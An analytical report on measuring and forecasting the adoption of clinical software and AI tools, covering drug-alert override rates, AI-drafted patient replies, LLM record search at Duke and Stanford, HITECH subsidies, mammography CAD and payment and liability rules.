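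The result gives less support to the idea that data entry decides which tools spread. Kouri and colleagues also recorded whether clinicians had to enter data themselves, and this factor did not appear in their final statistical model. But 47 of the 55 studies tested tools built into existing software, so there were few stand-alone programs like MYCIN to compare them with.

### Drug warnings and alert fatigue

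Drug warnings appear whether or not the clinician wants them, so the usual measure is the override rate, the share that clinicians dismiss without following. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The rates were about 56% to 96% for drug interactions and 82% to 97% for doses.

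A high override rate may mean that the alerts are unhelpful rather than that clinicians are ignoring good advice. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians checked patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. For drug interactions, the share they considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. So the software at some hospitals mostly wasted clinicians' time, while clinicians elsewhere dismissed warnings they should have followed.

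Both problems can come from alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings stop paying attention to warnings. It begins when suppliers set a low threshold for warnings. They have good reason to, because customers will blame them if the software misses a dangerous drug combination, while clinicians lose the time that unnecessary warnings take. Warnings can then outnumber drug orders. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts.

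Most of these warnings are false alarms, often because the software has too little information about the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts classed as "very severe" by a large teaching hospital's software. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. The software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not account for relevant test results, such as measurements of heart rhythm. One combination of blood thinners produced almost half of the alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

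If 13 of every 14 warnings are irrelevant, a physician who dismisses one without reading it will usually be right. The physician then gets into the habit of dismissing warnings, including the ones that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. They still overrode 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Some of those allergy records were probably wrong, but clinicians who were reading each alert carefully would surely have overridden a noticeably smaller share of the life-threatening ones.

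Adding warnings can lead physicians to catch fewer errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that physicians write 1,000 prescriptions, ten of them dangerous. At a strict setting, the software warns about 20 prescriptions, including six of the dangerous ones. Physicians read all 20 warnings and correct all six errors. At a more sensitive setting, the software warns about 200 prescriptions, including nine of the dangerous ones, but physicians now read only one warning in ten and correct about one error. They would have to read two-thirds of the 200 warnings to correct six.

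Hospitals can reduce the problem by removing unimportant alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had done this with their interaction alerts, and prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of overrides by the 62 prescribers who dismissed alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. Many alerts were therefore still unnecessary after screening, but about a third of the sampled overrides were mistakes.

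Override rates can also make warnings look less useful than they are, because a clinician may read a warning, dismiss it and still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did, more than half of the overridden alerts had some effect. But a hurried physician may choose whichever reason closes the window fastest, and the override log doesn't record what the physician did next, so researchers would have to check for later blood tests or dose changes.

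### Drafted replies to patient messages

Newer AI tools in the electronic health record produce similar logs. One of the most studied is a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the draft beside the message and can start from it or from a blank reply.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians used 20% of drafts on average. This figure averages each clinician's rate equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. The average clinician sent 79.3 replies, had a draft available for 59.4 of them and used 8.6 drafts, which is 14% of the replies that had a draft and 11% of all replies. The 20% is higher because some people who answered few messages used drafts often. Primary care pharmacists, for instance, had about 17 drafts each and used 44% of them on average, compared with 15% for primary care physicians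 and similar clinicians.

Other hospitals have had both lower and higher rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which clinicians used 12% of drafts and another in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. The second study began with physicians and had added nurses by the time of the higher figure, so the increase may not mean that any clinician used drafts more often. Clinicians in that study sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

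The definition of "used" matters even more in a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians at a teaching hospital in Groningen started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. The researchers also compared each draft with the message the clinician sent. The two texts matched by at least 10% in only 43% of the replies that started from a draft, so by this stricter definition clinicians used the draft in 25% of all replies. In the other replies that started from a draft, clinicians had presumably deleted or rewritten nearly all of it. Use also varied by specialty, from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, where there were only 27 replies.

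Clinicians may ignore drafts because the drafts save little time. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues used access logs to time 10,679 replies by physicians in San Diego, some with drafts and some without (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, 2024). With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply, since they had to read the draft as well as the message. Their writing time did not change significantly, and their replies were 17.9% longer. In Groningen, a reply that kept a meaningful part of the draft took 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 seconds for one written from scratch.

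These studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and current models should write drafts that need less correction. But physicians who can answer a message in a minute can't save much time, and they still have to read a better draft. They would save more time if they trusted drafts enough to send them after a glance, but they would also catch fewer errors.

### Searching the record with a language model

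Reading a long patient record takes much more time than answering a message, so a tool that searches and summarises the record can save more time. Duke University's health system built Scout, which answers questions about a patient and cites the notes and results it used. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses Scout's logs from September 2025 to August 2026. Duke opened Scout to physicians and several other groups across the system on 9 July 2026, but each person first had to take a course of about 11 minutes.

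| Stage reached at Duke | People | Share of eligible accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for access | 8,306 | 100% |
| Completed the course by 6 August | 2,671 | 32% |
| Completed the course and used Scout by 6 August | 2,080 | 25% |
| Used Scout in the week of 13 July | 1,299 | At most 16% |

The weekly figure is a maximum because it includes some nurses and other staff who had joined earlier and were not among the 8,306. Duke could correctly have reported in a July survey that it had a language model for searching records throughout the system, even though three-quarters of the eligible clinicians had not yet tried it.

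Most of those who did not use Scout had not taken the course. Of those who had, 77.9% used Scout, typically within two days. The tool seems to have been useful, since an earlier randomised trial at Duke found that it cut the time spent on a task by 37.6%. Yet having to take an 11-minute course, or simply not having got round to it, was apparently enough to keep most clinicians from using it in the first month. More started later, and by 22 September 3,258 people had completed the course.

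Many people who tried Scout did not keep using it. Among those who started early enough for Yeh and colleagues to follow them, 59.8% used it in the month after their first, 47.5% in the third month and 45.9% in the sixth. The small drop after the third month suggests that a little under half had become regular users, although the later figures cover fewer people. Nearly all of these people joined before the general launch, many as volunteers, so later users may behave differently. The 20% of users who gave Scout the most tasks per day of use accounted for 59% of all tasks.

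A forecaster could fit a Bass model to first-time users at Duke to project how many people will try the tool, but would need a separate estimate of how many will keep using it.

Stanford's similar tool, ChatEHR, started more slowly. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that Stanford made it available to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 people, about 15% of that number, completed the training, and only about 100 used the tool on a given day. Staff could already use language models with patient data on a separate Stanford website, but they had to copy text from the record into it, which limited its use.

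ChatEHR's early figures were a poor guide to later use. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, which doesn't specify how recently someone must have used the tool to count as active. The page also attributes 60% of usage to automated jobs, such as screening charts for patients who might be suitable for hospice care. Nobody has to open a chat window for these jobs, so counting only the clinicians who do would miss most of the system's use.

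Hospital logs also leave out tools the hospital does not run. If a physician uses a personal phone to ask a public chatbot about treatment guidelines, the logs do not record it. Such use may be common, since summarising research and standards of care was the most frequent use of AI in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey.

### Insurance claims for AI devices

Insurance claims cover the whole United States, whereas most log studies cover one institution. A clinician's claim for a procedure includes a code from a standard list called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Some codes are specifically for procedures that use AI, so researchers can count how often clinicians billed for them.

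*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023) measured the use of these devices in a database of 11 billion claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then authorised more than 500 medical AI devices. Only two kinds had accumulated more than 10,000 claims: those that assess coronary artery disease (narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart) and those that diagnose diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes). A preprint of the study, *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, gives the period as January 2015 to June 2023. A device used over that whole period would have passed 10,000 claims with an average of about 100 a month nationwide.

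Use was also geographically uneven. Higher-income areas, metropolitan areas and areas with academic medical centres were much more likely to have any claims for medical AI. This is a particular concern for eye screening, because AI that reads retinal photographs could help most where there are few eye specialists.

The number of authorised devices has since grown much faster than the number of billing codes. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices by July 2025. In 2026, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, from the data company Serif Health, tracked 48 CPT codes for AI, covering 21 groups of procedures. Several devices can share a code, but most devices probably still have no code that would identify them in a claim.

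Claims miss a lot of use because, as Serif Health points out, much medical AI is part of a larger service or can't be billed separately. ECG software and the Epic sepsis model, for example, are widely installed but produce no claims of their own. A device with few claims may be rare, or it may be common but unbillable, so a forecaster has to find out which before treating a low count as a sign of failure.

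A billing code can also increase the use it measures. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) notes that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Claims data are therefore better for tracking devices that insurers pay for separately than for comparing those devices with AI in general.

### Converting installed to used

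A forecaster who has only a survey figure can roughly estimate use by multiplying the share of hospitals that have the tool, the share of clinicians at those hospitals who have access, and the share of eligible cases in which those clinicians use it. Drafted replies are a good example because researchers have measured the third share.

In the 2025 hospital survey, 42% of hospitals used AI to draft messages to patients. No survey reports how many clinicians at those hospitals had access, so suppose that half did. Clinicians with access used a draft for about 11% of all their replies in the study where the average clinician's rate was 20%. The estimate is then

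0.42 × 0.50 × 0.11 ≈ 0.023

or about 2% of replies to patients. A more optimistic forecaster might assume that 90% of clinicians have access and that they use 36% of drafts, the highest rate in the studies that Hu and colleagues describe. If a draft is available for 75% of replies, these clinicians use one for 27% of their replies, and the estimate rises to about 10%. If "used" instead means keeping a meaningful part of the draft, and US clinicians rewrite drafts as heavily as those in Groningen, the first estimate falls to about 1%.

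Each share has to apply only to what remains after the previous step, so the second factor must be the share of clinicians with access at hospitals that have the tool. A forecaster who instead used the share of all US clinicians with access would reduce the estimate twice for hospitals that lack the tool, and the result would be too low.

Multiplying average access by average use can also give too low a figure when hospitals that give more clinicians access also use the tool more often. Suppose that, at one of two equally sized hospitals, 90% of clinicians have access and use the tool in 30% of cases, while at the other, 10% have access and use it in 10% of cases. Average access is 50% and average use is 20%, which multiply to 10%. But the tool is used in 27% of all cases at the first hospital and 1% at the second, or 14% overall. Hospital size causes a similar error. Epic's customers are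 larger than average and more likely to have generative AI, so the 42% of hospitals with drafting tools probably handle more than 42% of messages.

Despite these errors, the calculation helps a forecaster see which share matters most. The first estimate would rise from about 2% of replies to 5.5% if every US hospital installed a drafting tool and nothing else changed. It would rise to 10.5% if no more hospitals installed one but clinicians with access used drafts for half of their replies.

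## Changes in payment and law as natural experiments

Tools such as barcode checks spread even though they gave clinicians extra work. Changes in payment or law help show how much buyers and governments decide what spreads, because the payment or rules change on a known date while the tool stays much the same. The largest such change in health IT was the HITECH Act of 2009, and researchers disagree about how large its effect was.

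### What the HITECH Act paid for

The Act offered money to hospitals and physicians who treated patients on Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over, or Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. To get most of this money, hospitals and physicians had to own a certified EHR and show "meaningful use" of a list of its functions. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes three increasingly demanding stages of this requirement, the first of which set clinicians 15 core objectives.

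Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, explain how the government calculated payments to hospitals. For a hospital that discharged between 1,150 and 23,000 patients a year, the starting amount was

$1,770,000 + $200 × discharges

Medicare paid this amount multiplied by its share of the hospital's inpatient care, and Medicaid did the same if it covered at least 10% of patients. For a hospital with 10,000 discharges, the amount was $3.77 million. If Medicare covered 40% of its care and Medicaid covered 15%, the hospital would have received 55% of that amount, or about $2.1 million, in its first year. Over the next three years, it would have received 75%, 50% and 25% of the first payment, for a total of about $5.2 million. An advanced EHR cost at least $10 million, so the subsidy would have covered at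 most about half.

Physicians could claim up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, according to the Indian Health Service's *Medicare and Medicaid Incentives for EPs*. To get the first Medicaid payment, they only had to adopt, install or upgrade a certified EHR, while Medicare required proof of use from the start. *Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Program Basics* shows that the Medicare maximum fell to $39,000 and then $24,000 for physicians who started late.

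From 2015 Medicare also penalised physicians and hospitals that did not show meaningful use. These physicians lost 1% of their Medicare fees, a cut that could eventually rise to 5%, according to the Indian Health Service's *Incentive Reductions*. The hospitals lost a quarter of the yearly increase in their Medicare rates, and later three-quarters. By September 2018 the government had paid out $38.4 billion, including $21.8 billion to about 5,000 hospitals, according to *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid.

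### Hospitals that could claim and hospitals that could not

The law let general hospitals claim incentive payments but excluded rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals (American Hospital Association, 2016), which gave researchers a comparison group. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used the association's surveys for 2008 to 2015 to compare 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. They counted a hospital as an adopter if it had at least a basic EHR.

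The share of eligible hospitals with a basic EHR rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) calls these figures "annual adoption rates", which readers could mistake for the share of hospitals that had an EHR.

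The 14.2 points are not all an effect of the law. Growth among ineligible hospitals also sped up, from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year, and the law paid them nothing. Adler-Milstein and Jha therefore subtracted the change among ineligible hospitals from the change among eligible ones, a method called difference-in-differences. With the rounded figures, this is

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8

The study's published estimate of the law's effect is 7.9 points a year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017), a news report on the study. A forecaster who credited the law with all 14.2 points would put its effect at nearly twice that estimate.

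The method assumes that, without the law, growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This is doubtful because the ineligible hospitals started further behind, and if adoption follows an S-shaped curve, it speeds up sooner in the group that is further along. *Hospitals ineligible for federal meaningful use have low rates of EHR adoption*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported early adoption of 12% among general hospitals, compared with 6% among long-term acute care hospitals, 4% among rehabilitation hospitals and 2% among psychiatric hospitals.

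The Bass model gives an idea of how much the unequal start matters. Suppose Congress had never passed the law and both groups followed the same curve, with p = 0 and q = 0.35. Hospitals starting at 9% would have gained 3.3 points a year for two years and then 6.6 points a year for the next five. Hospitals starting at 3% would have sped up from 1.2 to 3.1 points a year. Difference-in-differences would then show an effect of about 1.4 points a year, even without the law. The unequal start could therefore explain some of the 7.9 points, but probably not most of them.

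The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to money. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, lists barriers for mental health and substance use providers, including a lack of certified vendors for their specialty and products that fit the meaningful use criteria poorly. The law may have made these problems worse, since software companies had good reason to focus on customers who had subsidies to spend. In that case, the ineligible hospitals would have adopted more without the law, and the comparison overstates its effect.

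The HITECH Act may also have helped hospitals that didn't qualify for its payments, by giving software companies revenue to improve their products. If so, comparing these hospitals with those that did qualify would underestimate the effect of the payments. Adoption at rehabilitation hospitals rose from less than 5% in 2009 to about 20% in 2013 without federal payments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR adoption lagging for hospitals that don’t qualify for incentive programs*.

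### Comparing hospitals by the size of their subsidy

To avoid comparing unlike hospitals, Dranove and colleagues studied only general hospitals that could claim the payments. They calculated each hospital's expected payment as a share of its operating costs, using patient data from before the law so that a hospital couldn't affect the result by changing which patients it admitted. They then tested whether adoption sped up more at hospitals with more to gain. They left out hospitals that belonged to larger systems, because a parent company might have made the decision.

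Until 2008, the relationship between the payment a hospital would later be due and its likelihood of adopting was stable. In 2009 and 2010, hospitals due larger payments became relatively more likely to adopt. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimated that it would have reached 67% without the payments, so the law added about 10 points in three years. They projected that adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 without the payments, which means the payments brought it forward by two years.

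This made each extra adopter expensive, because hospitals that already had an EHR, or would soon have bought one, could claim too. An average payment of $6.2 million went to 77% of hospitals, while only 10% had adopted because of the law:

$6.2 million × 0.77 / 0.10 ≈ $48 million per extra adopter

The calculation is a little harsh because the government was also paying for better use of existing systems, which Dranove and colleagues did not measure.

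Their estimate is much smaller than Adler-Milstein and Jha's, partly because it uses data only up to 2011, the first year of payments. They also counted a hospital as an adopter once it signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, computerised order entry or physicians' notes, so their adoption rate starts at 48% in 2008, when only 9% of hospitals had a basic EHR. The payments may have done more to get hospitals to finish their systems than to sign a first contract. Comparing hospitals with different subsidies would also miss any effect that was the same for all of them, such as greater confidence in government-certified software.

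Both studies nevertheless found that the law made hospitals adopt faster. Nobody could have predicted this speedup from adoption figures up to 2008, because Congress had not yet acted and, according to Dranove and colleagues, its decision was unexpected. It is much less certain whether the law changed how many hospitals would eventually adopt. If it only brought adoption forward by two years, it would matter greatly to a three-year forecast but hardly at all to a twenty-year one.

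### Physicians' offices

The evidence of an effect on physicians is weaker. Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues fitted Bass curves and a related curve to survey data on office-based physicians, then looked for extra adoption in 2009 and 2010, when physicians could anticipate the payments, and from 2011 to 2013, when they received them. The share of physicians with any EHR may have been as much as 7 percentage points above the level expected without the law, but the difference was not statistically significant and became smaller or negative in other versions of the model. The researchers found no substantial effect on basic EHRs. Healthcare Dive reported their conclusion that adoption came mostly from physicians imitating their peers "or responding to mandates".

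When a government announces a subsidy and physicians respond gradually, adoption grows over time. The imitation term in the Bass model also grows as adopters accumulate, so an estimate of imitation fitted to those years can include some of the law's effect.

The estimated effect of the law also depends on the choice of curve. According to ONC, 21% of physicians had an EHR in 2004 and 42% in 2008. A straight line through these points reaches 73.5% in 2014, and a simple S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches 76.5%. The actual figure was 83%, so the law's apparent effect is 9.5 points with the straight line and 6.5 points with the S-shaped curve. About a dozen yearly observations are too few to show which curve is right. Mennemeyer's own group got a more favourable result in an earlier analysis of primary care physicians. In *Influence of HITECH Subsidy Payments on the Rate of Adoption*, Ford, Mennemeyer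 and colleagues (2014) found that the subsidies encouraged adoption, though unevenly across types of provider.

The lack of a significant effect is therefore not good evidence that there was none. This method could easily have missed a true effect of 7 points, which would have been valuable. The hospital studies could compare hospitals with other hospitals, but Mennemeyer and colleagues had to compare physicians with a projection of what the same physicians would otherwise have done.

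Physicians may also have responded less than hospitals. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggested that hospitals were better organised to handle a complicated incentive program, and that the market for office software was less mature in 2009. An EHR could also cost a practice revenue on top of the purchase price. In a 2015 survey sponsored by the software company Kareo and cited by Healthcare Dive, 37% reported seeing fewer patients after adopting one. Lost visits could quickly use up the $44,000 incentive.

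### Computer-aided detection in mammography

HITECH helped spread a tool that most hospitals would probably have bought eventually, but Medicare's payments for computer-aided detection (CAD) helped spread one that nobody had shown to be beneficial in ordinary practice. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they need further investigation.

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected mammograms. In 2001 radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare began paying for it that year and raised the payment in 2002. By 2004 radiologists used it for 39% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and by 2008 for 74%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization*. These figures come from claims, so they measure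 use and not just installation.

Payment was probably not the only cause. Many clinics were replacing film with digital mammography in the same years, and CAD is easier to run on an image that is already digital. CAD also required no data entry from radiologists. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of why radiologists used CAD, lists better detection rates, time saved by not having a second radiologist read each image, and, in some settings, profitability. No comparison group of clinics went without the payment, so the share of the growth that payment caused is unknown.

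Large studies of ordinary practice then found little or no benefit. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported on mammography at 43 US centres, seven of which had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports their finding that CAD reduced radiologists' overall accuracy. At the seven centres, the biopsy rate rose by about 20% after they adopted CAD, but the number of cancers found hardly changed.

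Few mammograms in that study involved CAD, and radiologists were still getting used to it. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined a much larger set of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 without. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* cites their study as one of several that found no improvement in accuracy.

| Measure | Seven centres before CAD | Seven centres after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
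|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The rise from 80.4% to 84.0% could easily be due to chance. Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so radiologists may have used it for harder cases or at different kinds of clinic. But the later study adjusted for age, breast density and time since the last mammogram, and its sample was large enough that a substantial benefit should have appeared. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, CAD was associated with more missed cancers, though this subgroup result deserves less confidence. One possible reason is that radiologists pay less attention to areas it hasn't marked.

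By then CAD was costing more than $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 for it per mammogram, and many private insurers paid over $20. Clinics kept CAD despite the negative studies. According to Radiology Business, 91.4% of digital mammography centres had it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

Insurers did little to discourage the use of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Kaiser Permanente's *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography* (2016) shows that the company's Washington State health plan stopped paying separately for CAD in March 2016, then accepted it again in 2017 because new billing codes combined it with the mammogram. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), a guide to the codes, explained that radiologists now typically performed CAD with mammography and that the new codes reflected "the current standard of care". Separate payment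 had encouraged wide use of CAD, and that wide use became the reason for including it in the basic service.

Since 2017 a clinic has received the same fee whether or not it uses CAD. A fall in use after that date would be good evidence that the extra fee had sustained it, but researchers can no longer measure use from insurance claims, because one billing code covers mammograms with and without the software. Removing a payment does not necessarily reverse the adoption it caused. Many clinics probably kept CAD, since they had already paid for it and a radiologist who turned it off might worry about being sued over a missed cancer.

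### Permission, mandates and central purchasing

Governments can also influence which technologies spread by changing payment rules, without paying for equipment. Before March 2020, Medicare generally paid for video visits only when the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to take part. The government then extended coverage to patients at home anywhere in the country and paid physicians the same as for an office visit. Medicare patients had fewer than a million telehealth visits in 2019 and more than 50 million in 2020.

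The technology had existed for years, so its merit alone can't explain the jump in telehealth use. The new rules alone can't explain it either, because patients and physicians were also avoiding waiting rooms during the Covid-19 pandemic. When offices reopened, telehealth use fell well below its peak even though Medicare kept most of the new rules, which suggests that the pandemic had caused much of the increase. Use remained far above its 2019 level, particularly in mental health care, where a physical examination matters less. The new rules seem to have had a lasting effect mainly where telehealth suited the work. They were also temporary, and they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed them.

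Electronic prescribing of controlled drugs, such as opioids, offers a cleaner comparison, since the same physicians could send other prescriptions from the same software. Federal rules banned electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs until 2010, then allowed them but required prescribers to prove their identity and complete an extra security step for each prescription. Permission alone did not lead to wide use when the tool added work. Even in 2014, when most physicians sent other prescriptions electronically, very few sent controlled ones this way.

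New York made electronic prescribing compulsory in March 2016, with penalties and some exceptions, and most of its controlled prescriptions soon became electronic. Most other states later passed mandates, and Medicare added a requirement for its drug plans. Some of the national growth would have happened anyway as software companies added the security step. But New York's change was too fast to be explained by physicians gradually adopting a convenience, and electronic prescribing had not become more pleasant for them.

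Taiwan's national health insurer used its power as the only buyer to require clinic physicians to submit claims by computer, and it offered no special payments for meaningful use, according to *Importance-Satisfaction Analysis for Primary Care Physicians’ Perspective on EHRs in Taiwan*. Physicians who must have a computer to get paid for their services have already paid part of the cost of keeping electronic records.

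Heavy government spending can also fail, as it did in England. The National Programme for IT began in 2002 and had difficulty meeting expectations (Alkan, Huijsdens and colleagues, 2025, *Electronic Health Records*). The programme signed regional contracts worth billions of pounds with a few large companies to install a standard record system in every hospital. Hospitals had little say in the choice of product, and many found that it didn't fit how they worked. Two of the main contractors left, deliveries ran years late, and in 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme, which had not provided the planned records.

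The same programme did succeed in putting digital X-ray systems into hospitals across England by about the end of 2007. These were mature products that replaced film, saved staff from searching for lost images and took their data straight from the scanner, whereas electronic hospital records required every department to change how it worked. American hospitals received less than the full cost of an EHR but could choose their own product, and that choice may have mattered more than the amount of money. One failed programme can't prove this, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

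### Payment and liability rules for clinical AI in 2026

No law comparable to HITECH pays US hospitals to adopt AI. For most inpatient stays, Medicare pays a fixed amount that depends mainly on the diagnosis, so a hospital that adds an AI tool usually receives nothing extra. Medicare can grant a supplement for new technology, as it did in 2020 for software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes, but these supplements last only two or three years. AI tools have more chances of separate payment in outpatient care. AI that reads retinal photographs without a physician has had its own billing code since 2021, and software that measures plaque in the coronary arteries got a permanent code in January 2026. Many other AI services have only temporary codes, and insurers can refuse to pay for them.

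There is no separate payment for an ambient scribe, a drafted reply to a patient or a search of the record. Yet most hospitals already use ambient scribes, so a tool can spread without a separate fee when the buyer expects to benefit in other ways. A hospital may recover the cost if physicians see more patients, stay in their jobs longer or write notes that support higher charges. Hospitals have much less reason to buy a tool that mainly prevents illness years later, because the savings go largely to insurers and patients.

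Medicare is also experimenting with payment for results. Its ACCESS program, announced in December 2025 and planned to start in July 2026, pays participating organisations when patients with conditions such as high blood pressure improve, and lets the organisations choose the technology. This should favour tools that work without a clinician's time, which bring in little revenue when Medicare pays by the visit.

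Liability rules still favour tools whose output a clinician checks. Under US malpractice law, clinicians must generally act as a reasonably careful colleague would, and they remain responsible for AI-written notes they sign and AI advice they follow. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so it is uncertain how they will divide blame between clinician, hospital and developer. When a tool acts alone, someone else has to accept the risk, as the company behind the first autonomous retinal system agreed to do for its diagnoses. Since 2025, California has added a smaller incentive for review by requiring a notice on AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed clinician has read them first.

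The law could later encourage adoption instead. If most radiologists use a tool, a lawyer can ask why a defendant didn't, and the history of CAD suggests that a tool can become standard practice before anyone has shown that it helps. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a patient harmed by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. This may reassure hospitals and make some developers more cautious about selling there.

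Forecasters can often see payment changes coming. Medicare usually proposes the next year's physician fees in the summer and finalises them in November, and new billing codes appear months before they take effect. The details worth checking are whether a new rule pays for purchase, use or results, whether it pays the organisation that bears the cost, and when it expires. An announced penalty can influence adoption before it starts. Physicians and hospitals, for example, had years to prepare for the HITECH cuts.

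When a decision is still open, a forecaster should estimate adoption separately for each outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Medicare will start paying for a particular tool, that 60% of hospitals would then use it within three years, and that only 20% would do so otherwise. The average forecast is

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 20% = 32%

But adoption will probably end up near 20% or near 60%, depending on what Medicare decides. Someone who fits a smooth curve to the early figures and reports a narrow range around 32% would probably be wrong either way.

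## Controlled studies of what the tools changed

Most US mammography centres had computer-aided detection for years without good evidence that it helped patients, so wide use is weak evidence of benefit. Controlled studies are better evidence. Researchers have run well over a hundred on decision support and, since 2024, a handful on ambient scribes. They are unlikely to assign hospitals at random to buy an EHR, so they study whole record systems by comparing hospitals that bought them at different times or not at all.

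### Decision support: more recommended care, little measured change in health

Kawamoto and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials and found that decision support significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of them. Of the design features they examined, four were associated with success: giving advice automatically as part of clinicians' normal work, recommending an action instead of only assessing the patient, giving the advice at the time and place of the decision, and generating it by computer. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice, compared with a little under half of the others.

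McDonald's printed reminders would have met these apparent criteria for success. But *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 trials and found that two of the main criteria, automatic advice and advice at the time of care, did not predict success. Systems that showed their advice inside an EHR or order entry screen did worse than other systems, with an odds ratio of 0.37. At that ratio, if a tool outside the EHR had a 65% chance of improving care, a similar tool inside it would have a chance of about 41%.

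Roshanov and colleagues think alert fatigue may be the reason, since a prompt in an EHR often competes with many others. If they are right, building a tool into the EHR helps it get installed but can make each piece of advice less effective. But the comparison is across trials of different tools, so something else about the EHR-based systems could explain the result.

Systems that made clinicians give a reason for overriding advice had about 11 times the odds of success of systems that did not, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 64. Making advice hard to override also has risks. In one trial that Roshanov and colleagues describe, a warning about combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic was very hard to dismiss. Prescribers dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist telephoned them. The researchers stopped the trial because the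 warning had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

Trials run by a system's developers had more than four times the odds of a positive result compared with trials run by others. Developers may be slower to publish failures, or they may know better how to make their system work. Either way, another hospital should expect worse results than the developers report.

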